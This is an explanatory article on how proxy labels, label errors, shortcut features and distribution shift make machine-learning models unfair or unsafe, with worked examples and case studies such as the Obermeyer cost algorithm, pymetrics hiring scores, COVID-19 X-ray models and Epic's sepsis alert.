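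The same happens to individual patients. If a patient's true chance of needing care is *r*, and clinics record need in that patient's group with probability *c*, the patient's score is *r* × *c*. A patient with a 40% chance of needing care scores 36% in group A but 24% in group B. If the hospital offers help to everyone who scores above 30%, patients qualify when their true risk exceeds about 33% in group A and 50% in group B.

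More records from the same clinics would not help, just as extra ratings did not help the hiring model. They would make the 18% figure for group B more precise, but it would still be 12 points too low.

Checking the scores against the records doesn't help either. Among patients who score 24%, 24% in each group have a recorded need for care, so the model looks equally accurate for both groups. In reality, 27% of these patients in group A and 40% in group B need care. Only a separate measure of need would reveal this difference.

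The unfairness in this example depends on whether the model can distinguish the groups. If it could not, and the groups were the same size, it would apply the average recording rate of 0.75 to everyone. All the scores would be too low, but equally needy patients would get equal scores.

### Cost in place of illness

The best-known real case involves software that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The study used the product's inputs, label and scores, along with later medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013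 and 2015.

The product used the previous year's insurance claims as inputs and left out race. Its label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the product predicted its label, cost, well for both groups. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

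Both findings hold because the hospital's Black patients received less care for the same illness. Their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it does not explain the gap. The paper suggests that the gap may come from lower trust in the health system, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and practical obstacles such as transport and work.

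The direction of the bias surprised Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers. He told Chakradhar (2019), in *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, that if the health system serves Black patients badly, they should be sicker and the software should flag them more often. They were sicker, with 58% more chronic conditions on average, but their costs were only 12% higher, and the software used only the costs.

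To estimate the effect on who gets help, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers got that figure by swapping patients whose illnesses they already knew about, and a retrained model might not reach it. In a separate experiment, they trained three new models that differed only in the label and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

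| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Review by doctors had little effect. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been selected at random.

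The patient records came from a single hospital, which limits how far the results apply, but the product's maker repeated part of the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. The central finding therefore holds well beyond one hospital, but the 46.5% figure and the results in the table lack that wider support.

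A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a doctor has to diagnose each one. If Black patients are underdiagnosed as well as undertreated, the count understates how ill they are. The blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, and they support the same conclusion.

### Why adding information can make a score worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model every available feature can make it worse when the label is a proxy. Developers often do this because they expect training to ignore features that don't help.

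Their main example is a score that predicts arrest as a stand-in for crime. Suppose, for illustration, that in each of two neighbourhoods half the people being assessed offend often and half occasionally, and that police patrol one neighbourhood much more heavily.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent offender's chance of arrest in a year | 80% | 40% |
| Occasional offender's chance of arrest in a year | 40% | 10% |
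| Frequent offenders among people arrested last year | 67% | 80% |
| Chance that a person arrested last year is arrested again this year | 67% | 34% |

Heavy patrols catch more occasional offenders, so an arrest in a heavily policed neighbourhood is weaker evidence of frequent offending. A model whose only input is past arrests gives the same score to everyone arrested last year. When neighbourhood is added as an input, the model gives those from the heavily policed neighbourhood a 67% chance of another arrest and the others 34%. Its predictions of arrest improve, but it now gives the higher score to the group that offends less often on average.

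The general result compares two models that each predict the proxy as well as their inputs allow. One, *f*(*X*), uses features *X*, and the other, *f*(*X*, *Z*), also uses *Z*. If *Y* is the true outcome and E means the average over people, then

E[(*f*(*X*, *Z*) − *Y*)²] − E[(*f*(*X*) − *Y*)²] ≥ −2 × E[Cov(*f*(*X*, *Z*), *Y* | *X*)]

The left side is the extra error, measured against the truth, from adding *Z*. The covariance on the right is negative if, among people with the same *X*, those with higher scores from the larger model tend to have lower true outcomes. The right side is then positive, so the larger model must do worse. A single feature with a linear effect should be left out if, among otherwise similar people, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the truth, or the reverse. When the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise,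 adding information generally helps, as is usually assumed.

Zanger-Tishler and her or his co-authors' rule also works on the hospital case.

Using a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, and the other left out past spending and demographics and used only the 128 features about current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. Because the data imitates records from the same hospital, the study adds a new result about method but no evidence from a second hospital.

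The rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing how a feature relates to an outcome that nobody has recorded. For 25,918 felony arrests in a US county, the researchers had data on later arrests but had to simulate later offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if they assumed people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, and hurt if they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. They suggest collecting the true outcome for a small subset of people, which can help a team decide which features to keep even if the subset is too small for training.

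### Comparing labels before training

A hospital with several possible labels would like to know which ones distort a group's need before it builds anything. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a measure for this called AEquity. The idea is that a good label should pick out similar patients in every group. If "high cost" picks out moderately ill white patients and very ill Black ones, the label is suspect. The method has four steps:

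1. Take a small sample with equal numbers from each group, along with all the candidate labels.
2. For each group and label, train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then rebuilds it, on samples of increasing size.
3. From the way the rebuilding error falls, estimate how many records it takes to learn that group's patterns.
4. Choose the label for which the estimates differ least between groups.

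The researchers tried this on 1,024 patients, about 3% of a set of insurance claims, with the three labels from the 2019 experiment. For total cost, the estimates of how many records were needed for high-risk Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 (0.47 on a base-2 log scale). For active chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the method favoured the same label as the earlier study. Among low-risk patients, some difference remained with every label.

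AEquity can only compare labels that someone has already collected, and it could miss a label that is wrong in the same way for both groups. A large difference between groups also does not show what caused it, as the paper acknowledges. In a US health survey, the measured difference between Black and white participants was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five. Deaths are hard to misrecord, so these differences probably came from something other than faulty labels. AEquity seems more useful for deciding which labels to investigate than for ruling out a problem with one.

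### Random mistakes

The cost label understated illness more for one group than for another. Labels can also be wrong at random, or they can accurately record an unfair decision. These three problems need different fixes.

If every label has the same chance *e* of being wrong, patients with a true risk of *r* appear as positive in the records at a rate of

*r*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *r*)*e* = *e* + *r*(1 − 2*e*)

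If 5% of labels are wrong, true risks of 10% and 40% appear in the data as 14% and 41%. The order stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so with enough data a model can still rank patients correctly. More data therefore helps here, although it did not help with the two groups of clinics.

When a hazard is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can make most of its labels wrong. If one road scene in 10,000 shows a person lying in the road and 1% of labels are wrong, a million scenes contain 99 correctly labelled hazards and 9,999 ordinary scenes labelled as hazards. Only about one in a hundred of the scenes labelled as hazards actually shows one, and someone has to check them all by eye before a team can train or test on them.

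Random mistakes also blur comparisons between models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and paid people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set, and they published corrections. Tests for language models have the same problem. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contained errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, and they released 5,700 re-checked questions from across the exam. When two models both score above 90% on the original exam, a gap of a point or two may be due more to errors in the exam than to a difference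 between the models.

### Mistakes that fall on one group

Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, miss low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. If a hospital used these readings as its label for low oxygen, a model trained on them would reproduce the misses. Training could partly correct for the errors if the readings were only an input, the label was reliable, and the model could identify whose readings ran too high.

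The same article notes that the dermatologists who label pictures for skin-disease software are less accurate on darker skin. Collecting more pictures of darker skin to fix a shortage of examples would therefore raise the share of wrong labels unless the labelling also improved.

A team that guesses which group has the most wrong labels may guess wrong. Gulamali and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays labelled as showing no abnormality, in which the rate of wrong labels did not vary significantly by race or sex but was higher for patients over 80. A team can measure the error rate for each group by having specialists re-examine a random sample from it, which takes far less work than relabelling everything.

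### Accurate records of unfair decisions

A company's hiring records can be accurate and still train a model to discriminate. If managers turned down qualified women, the records correctly label those women "not hired", and a model trained to predict hiring decisions will give similar women low scores. Checking the records for errors will not fix this, so the company has to choose a different label, such as later job performance. But supervisors' ratings of performance can also be prejudiced, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

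Amazon had this problem with an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Reuters reported in October 2018 that the company had trained its models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Engineers neutralised these terms but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. People often cite the case as an example of a model copying biased decisions, though the small number of women among past applicants may also have contributed.

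*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provided much better data on hiring software in use than was previously available. The study, whose results Stanford University announced in *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026), covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company pymetrics screened all the applicants with online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed.

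For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The employer chose these employees. The label therefore meant roughly "plays like the people who already work here", so the model could repeat any unfairness in how those people got their jobs.

The researchers used a US standard under which a group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is below four fifths of the rate for the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, which meets the standard. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, notes that pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in its own pooled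 analysis, and that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The software recommends 30 Black and 60 white applicants for the finance job, and 70 Black and 60 white applicants for the warehouse job. The pooled rates are 50% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the finance job alone is 0.5.

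When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figure was 14.74%. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports these percentages as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications; the shares of applicants are 30.70% and 18.53%.) If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants in the affected positions at the same rate as the group it recommended most often, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. The analysis used only self-reported race, which about 60% of applicants did not provide, so the researchers think it understates the problem.

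Sharing one vendor also concentrated rejections on the same people. Applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, and different employers' models used many of the same measurements. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 under independent decisions.

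The researchers could not trace the racial disparities to the training data. They had the scores and recommendations but could not see how pymetrics developed its models, and they had no independent measure of the applicants' quality. One of them, Dan Jurafsky, told Stanford University that "we don't know what is causing these disparities". Plausible causes include employers' choice of model employees, the games themselves, and differences between the applicants for a job and the people on whom pymetrics tested its model. The company says it adjusts every model to avoid adverse impact, and outside researchers whom it funded confirmed this for the seven models they inspected.

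Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause of the disparity in their case because they knew the label and had a separate measure of illness to compare it with. To do the same for hiring, researchers would need the game results and race of the employees who served as positive examples, and some evidence of how well people did the job. They could then retrain the models with different employees or a different label and see whether the gaps shrank.

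## Changes between training and use that make a model less safe

Changes in a hospital's patients, treatments or instruments after training could make its alert model unsafe, even if the hospital trained the model on good, correctly labeled records of every kind of patient.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift means that the joint probability of a patient's record, *x*, and outcome, *y* (with *y* = 1 if the patient deteriorates), differs between training and use: *P*_train(*x*, *y*) ≠ *P*_use(*x*, *y*). This joint probability equals both *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*) and *P*(*y*) × *P*(*x* | *y*), and the three standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

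- **Covariate shift**: the mix of inputs *P*(*x*) changes, while the risk for a given input, *P*(*y* | *x*), stays the same.
- **Label shift**: the base rate *P*(*y*) changes, while *P*(*x* | *y*), the inputs typical of each outcome, stays the same.
- **Concept drift**: *P*(*y* | *x*) itself changes, so the same input now means something different.

Suppose the hospital's alert uses a single input, whether the patient's pulse is high. Of 1,000 patients in the training data, 200 had a high pulse, and 80 of them (40%) deteriorated. The other 800 had a normal pulse, and 40 of them (5%) deteriorated. The base rate of deterioration is 12%, and the model gives a score of 40% to patients with a high pulse and 5% to those with a normal pulse.

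The hospital then opens a heart unit, and the share of patients with a high pulse rises from 20% to 50%. A high pulse still carries a 40% risk, so this is covariate shift. Both scores remain correct, but an alert that goes off for every high pulse now goes off for 500 patients in every 1,000 instead of 200. Its error rate, counting both false alarms and missed patients, rises from 16% to 32.5%.

Now suppose that instead of the heart unit there is an outbreak of flu, which doubles the base rate to 24%. Patients who deteriorate look the same as before (two thirds have a high pulse), and so do patients who stay stable (about 14% have one). This is label shift. Of every 1,000 patients, 160 deteriorate with a high pulse and about 104 stay stable with one, so the risk for a high pulse is 61%. The model still gives 40%. If the hospital knows the old base rate *b* and the new one *b*′, it can correct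 a score *r* without retraining:

corrected score = (*b*′/*b*)*r* / [ (*b*′/*b*)*r* + ((1 − *b*′)/(1 − *b*))(1 − *r*) ]

With *b* = 0.12, *b*′ = 0.24 and *r* = 0.4, this gives 61%.

As an example of concept drift, suppose doctors start giving many patients a drug that slows the pulse. Some patients who are getting worse now have a normal pulse, so the risk for patients with a normal pulse rises from 5% to 12%. The hospital can't estimate the new risk from its old records, so it has to collect new outcomes. The same thing happens when doctors redefine a disease. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. International guidelines redefined it in 2016, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

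The heart unit and the flu outbreak are easy to confuse because each roughly doubles the number of patients who deteriorate. To tell them apart, the hospital has to look at outcomes among patients with a high pulse, whose risk stays at 40% after the heart unit opens but rises to 61% during the flu outbreak. If the hospital applied the label-shift correction after opening the heart unit, it would raise these patients' scores from the correct 40% to 59%. Real changes often mix all three kinds of shift, and any of the three can also make the model fail a fairness test it passed earlier.

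Test sets can introduce label shift because developers often add extra cases of a disease to have enough to count. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) warn in *High Time for Pathology AI* that predictive values from such tests may not apply to routine practice. For example, if a tool catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy samples, 90% of its warnings will be correct in a test set where half the samples are cancerous. In a clinic where 2% of samples are cancerous, only about 16% of the same tool's warnings will be correct.

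### Reweighting old records

For covariate shift there is a standard correction called importance weighting. Each training record gets a weight equal to the density of records like it in use, divided by their density in training:

*w*(*x*) = *P*_use(*x*) / *P*_train(*x*)

The team then trains or tests on the weighted average loss:

(1/*n*) × [ *w*(*x₁*)*J*(*f*(*x₁*), *y₁*) + … + *w*(*xₙ*)*J*(*f*(*xₙ*), *yₙ*) ]

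This works because *P*(*y* | *x*) is the same in training and use, so it cancels when one joint probability is divided by the other, leaving only the ratio of the inputs. The hospital therefore needs new records but not new outcomes. After the heart unit opens, a high-pulse record gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and a normal-pulse record gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The alert is wrong for 60% of patients with a high pulse and 5% of those with a normal one, so the weighted error on the old records is

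0.2 × 2.5 × 60% + 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% = 32.5%

which is the error rate the hospital will actually see.

Real records contain many measurements, so counting how often each combination occurs is impractical. A common workaround is to train a second model to distinguish old records from new ones. If there are equal numbers of each, a record predicted to be three times as likely to be new as old gets a weight of 3.

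The method fails for inputs that never appeared in training. Suppose the hospital starts admitting children, who make up 10% of its patients, and its old records contain only adults. For a child, *P*_train(*x*) is zero, so the ratio is undefined, and there are no records of children to weight. Each adult record gets a weight of 0.9. If the alert is wrong for 16% of adults, the weighted error is 14.4%, but the true error could be anywhere from 14.4%, if the alert is never wrong for children, to 24.4%, if it is always wrong for them.

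A few examples are only a little better than none. If two of the 1,000 old records were of children, each would get a weight of 50, and everything the hospital concluded about children would come from those two patients. The weighted set would carry about as much statistical information as 172 unweighted records.

### Conditions outside the training data

Gold miners in southern Africa have high rates of both tuberculosis and silicosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by silica dust. The two diseases can look alike on an X-ray, and the public datasets used to train tuberculosis software contain hardly any cases of silicosis. *The Case for Local AI Development* (Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems scored above 90% at separating diseased lungs from normal ones, on a scale where 50% is guessing. But the best system scored 81% at detecting tuberculosis among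 people who might have either disease or both.

The researchers also plotted how one publicly available model grouped about 2,000 X-rays of miners and a set of international X-rays. The international images separated into those with and without tuberculosis. The miners' images formed a single separate cluster, and those without tuberculosis lay closer to the international images with tuberculosis than to those without it. The plot is only a visual summary, with no statistical test, but it is consistent with the drop in scores. Image settings can also affect accuracy. Halving the resolution cut accuracy for silicosis by as much as 5% but left tuberculosis detection unchanged or slightly better, so a developer who tuned the settings for tuberculosis, the more common disease, would not notice the loss.

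A system that cannot handle every condition can still detect bad conditions and alert a person. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), stepped up an investigation into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) does this. FSD steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. NHTSA had opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By 2026 the case covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. According to Fox 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, Tesla introduced software to detect poor visibility when it switched from cameras and radar to cameras alone. CleanTechnica (2026) quotes NHTSA's concern that this software, "both as originally deployed and later updated", fails to detect poor visibility or warn the driver appropriately.

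NHTSA suspects that FSD fails to recognise poor visibility. This would be a safety risk because a driver who gets no warning has no reason to take over. NHTSA calls conditions such as fog and dust "relatively common" in driving. The suspected fault does not imply that FSD's training data had too few foggy or dusty scenes, and an investigation is not a finding that the cars are defective.

### The hospital mark

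A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no dependable link to the outcome. Suppose a team collects 1,000 X-rays of ill patients and 1,000 of healthy ones. Hospital A supplied 900 of the ill patients' images and 100 of the healthy patients' images, and hospital B supplied the rest. Each hospital's machine prints its own mark in the corner of the image. A model that uses only the mark, labelling A's images "ill" and B's "healthy", is right on 1,800 of the 2,000 images, or 90%. It also scores about 90% on images held back for testing, because they come from the same collection.

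If hospital A then uses the model on its own patients, the model flags everyone because every image carries A's mark. If 10% of the patients are ill, its accuracy is 10%. At hospital B, the model flags nobody, so it misses every ill patient. If 10% of the patients there are ill too, its accuracy is 90%, the same as in the test.

A model can learn a real sign of disease and still flag every patient at hospital A. Suppose a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, whichever hospital they attend. The shadow then multiplies the odds of illness by 4, and its absence divides them by 4. In the training data, hospital A's mark on an image multiplies the odds by 9. Half the training images show ill patients, so the odds start at 1, and an image from hospital A with no shadow gets odds of 9/4, a 69% chance of illness.

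Something similar happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many researchers announced models for detecting the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical one. Like the published models, it was trained on positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between these two sources therefore predicted the label every time, compared with 90% of the time for the hospital mark in the invented example.

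The model did well on images held back from training but lost half of its performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Maps of which parts of an image affected the score often highlighted the letters that technicians place on X-rays to mark left and right, as well as arrows and the image's edges. The researchers tested this by swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image. This shifted the scores in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Simpler models had the same weakness. So did models trained on the Spanish images, even though the positive and negative ones came from the same region.

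Testing a model at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that also work there. For example, if men are more likely to test positive at both hospitals, a model can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. The researchers found that their models could identify sex in X-rays from either source. The models also used patient positioning, which differed between positive and negative images in both sources. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

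These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that it was "safe to assume" clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. Later work suggests that careful data collection helps avoid shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search of four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for particular shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness and contrast. The researchers found them in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three collections curated by medical professionals, though those could still contain shortcuts the researchers didn't search for.

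### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose the shadow on the lung is a better sign, present in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. One model uses only the shadow and another uses only the hospital mark. Both score 90% on the held-back images. At hospital A, the shadow model still scores 90%, but the mark model flags every patient. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test don't determine which of several models is right, and the models differ in ways that matter only in use. Testing on more held-back images from the same collection would not help to choose between the two models, because their scores would still be equal.

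Terespolsky and colleagues show real models of this kind. Two X-ray models had almost the same accuracy, 80.14% and 80.22%, but an example heatmap for the first highlighted the wrong lung, while one for the second highlighted the actual nodule. A third model reached 95.46%, and its example heatmap highlighted a letter "J" in the corner of the image. A team choosing by accuracy would have picked the third model. However, one image per model is weak evidence, and Yousef and colleagues caution that such heatmaps do not prove how a model works.

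Models trained with the same recipe can behave differently because training starts from random numbers. In *When Oracle Conditioning Misleads Deployment*, Cao, Pham and Pham (2026) trained models to outline the heart in ultrasound images, with the current phase of the heartbeat as an additional input. The phase came from experts' annotations in training and in the usual test, but in a clinic, software would have to estimate it from the image.

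With the annotated phase, two differently trained models both scored 0.906, where 1 means a perfect match with the experts' outline. With the estimated phase, one scored 0.899 and the other 0.264. Their estimates of the phase were about equally accurate, so the gap came from how strongly each model depended on the phase. The researchers had designed the training method that produced the lower score as a stress test. They ran it three times with different random starts, and all three models did well with the annotated phase, but only one scored poorly with the estimated phase. When they added noise to the phase during training and used the estimated phase to choose among versions of the model, the score in use was 0.909.

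The remedy in that study was to test the model on the inputs it would receive in use. More generally, a team can choose between candidate models only with a test on which the models behave differently, such as one that uses only images from hospital A. Designing such a test requires some idea of what might go wrong. In Physics World, one of the COVID-19 researchers describes "a whole range of models" that randomness in training could produce from the same set of instructions.

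### Larger, more broadly trained models

Many developers now train a small classifier on top of a foundation model instead of training an image model from scratch. Someone else has already trained the foundation model on a large and varied collection of images. That collection may cover scanners, diseases and populations that a hospital's own collection lacks, so fewer inputs will be entirely new to the model.

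Shortcuts are harder to remove this way. Kina and Petersen (2026) found this in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, using X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a drain in the image suggests that someone has already made the diagnosis. In the training images, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, as did 25% of the others. Performance was measured with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An ordinary network scored 0.995 on test images where every ill patient had a drain and no healthy patient did. On images where this was reversed, it scored 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The reversed cases include patients with untreated collapsed lungs, who most need the software.

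Two medical foundation models did better overall but did not avoid the shortcut of relying on drains. A classifier built on one of them was overconfident about patients with drains and underconfident about those without. Kina and Petersen argue that if a model can identify drains, and drains predict the label, nothing in training discourages the classifier from using them. A better foundation model might identify drains more reliably.

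If half the training patients are ill, 75% of those with drains are ill and 25% of those without, so an image with no other evidence would score 75% with a drain and 25% without. To correct for this, Kina and Petersen recalibrated each group's scores separately, on validation images weighted so that ill and healthy patients counted equally in both groups. The ordinary network's AUROC on the reversed images rose from 0.23 to 0.73, so it had learned real signs of a collapsed lung, but the drains had outweighed them in its scores. Its AUROC on the easy images fell to 0.73 too, which is probably closer to its real ability. The method works only for a shortcut the team has already identified, and the software needs a record of whether each new patient has a drain. The main test sets were also small, at 100 images.

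Broad training helps less with the other kinds of shift. No training set contains next winter's base rate at a particular hospital or next year's definition of a disease. Fine-tuning on local records can supply some of the missing information, but Terespolsky and colleagues argue that it works poorly when good local data is scarce, as it is for the miners. Yousef and colleagues still want local testing for pathology tools, even though some pathology foundation models were trained on millions of slides.

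### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals have used a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records. In Epic's own studies at three sites, the alert's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The alert missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and went off for 18% of all patients. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

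Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results for 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. The Michigan study compared one hospital's results with the developer's claims. It did not follow the model's performance over the years, so it does not show that the model got worse over time, as people sometimes describe the case. Some of the gap also comes from how Epic labeled sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic had defined it by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise.

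In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and the new version was better at every site. All four sites had trained the new version locally, but Epic had also changed the type of model and dealt with known flaws in the method, so the comparison can't determine how much of the gain came from local data.

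The new version still does not transfer neatly between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. At the 60% setting, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

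The AUROC also depends on what researchers count. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.82 for the new version when they counted each visit once, and 0.72 when they counted every prediction. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### How models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) simulated deployments to test whether models get worse with time. They combined each of 32 datasets, all with several years of records, with each of four common types of model, giving 128 pairs. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time, and divided its error on the later data by its error at the start. They repeated this 20,000 times and found that performance degraded in 91% of the pairs.

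The 91% figure counts slow declines as well as sudden failures. It doesn't show that 91% of AI systems fail in use, though people often cite it that way. None of the 128 models was a deployed tool, and nobody retrained or repaired them, as a team running a real one might. Of the 32 datasets, 15 covered flight delays at US airports, 11 covered share prices, four came from hospital clinics, and two contained weather records from Basel.

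How fast a model loses accuracy evidently depends on the type of model as well as on how the world changes. Some models' errors barely changed for several years. On the same weather data, a simple linear model stayed accurate while a neural network worked well for a year and then failed badly. The datasets were deliberately chosen to have no abrupt changes, so a team watching only the data might have seen nothing alarming.

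In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in real use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, which is almost the same thing the invented alert predicted. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study. Kopanitsa measured AUROC and the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

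| System | AUROC before use | First six months | Later | Slope before use | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the ranking of patients hardly changed in the first six months, but their predicted risks were already inaccurate. With a calibration slope of 0.71, and ignoring a separate shift in the average, a patient scored at 80% has a true risk of about 73%, and one scored at 5% has a true risk of about 11%. The second error is more dangerous because staff would treat that patient as safe. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the problem late, because AUROC measures only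 how well the model ranks patients.

The decline was only weakly associated with patients' demographics. It was much more closely associated with missing inputs and late data, such as recent vital signs that nobody had entered yet or laboratory results still pending when the model ran. These changes in how the hospital works can alter a model's inputs even if its patients stay the same. The study does not establish that they caused the decline. Some of it could also come from staff acting on the alerts and preventing the predicted outcomes, a shift that the model itself causes. Because Kopanitsa excluded retrained systems, the results apply only to models that were not retrained.

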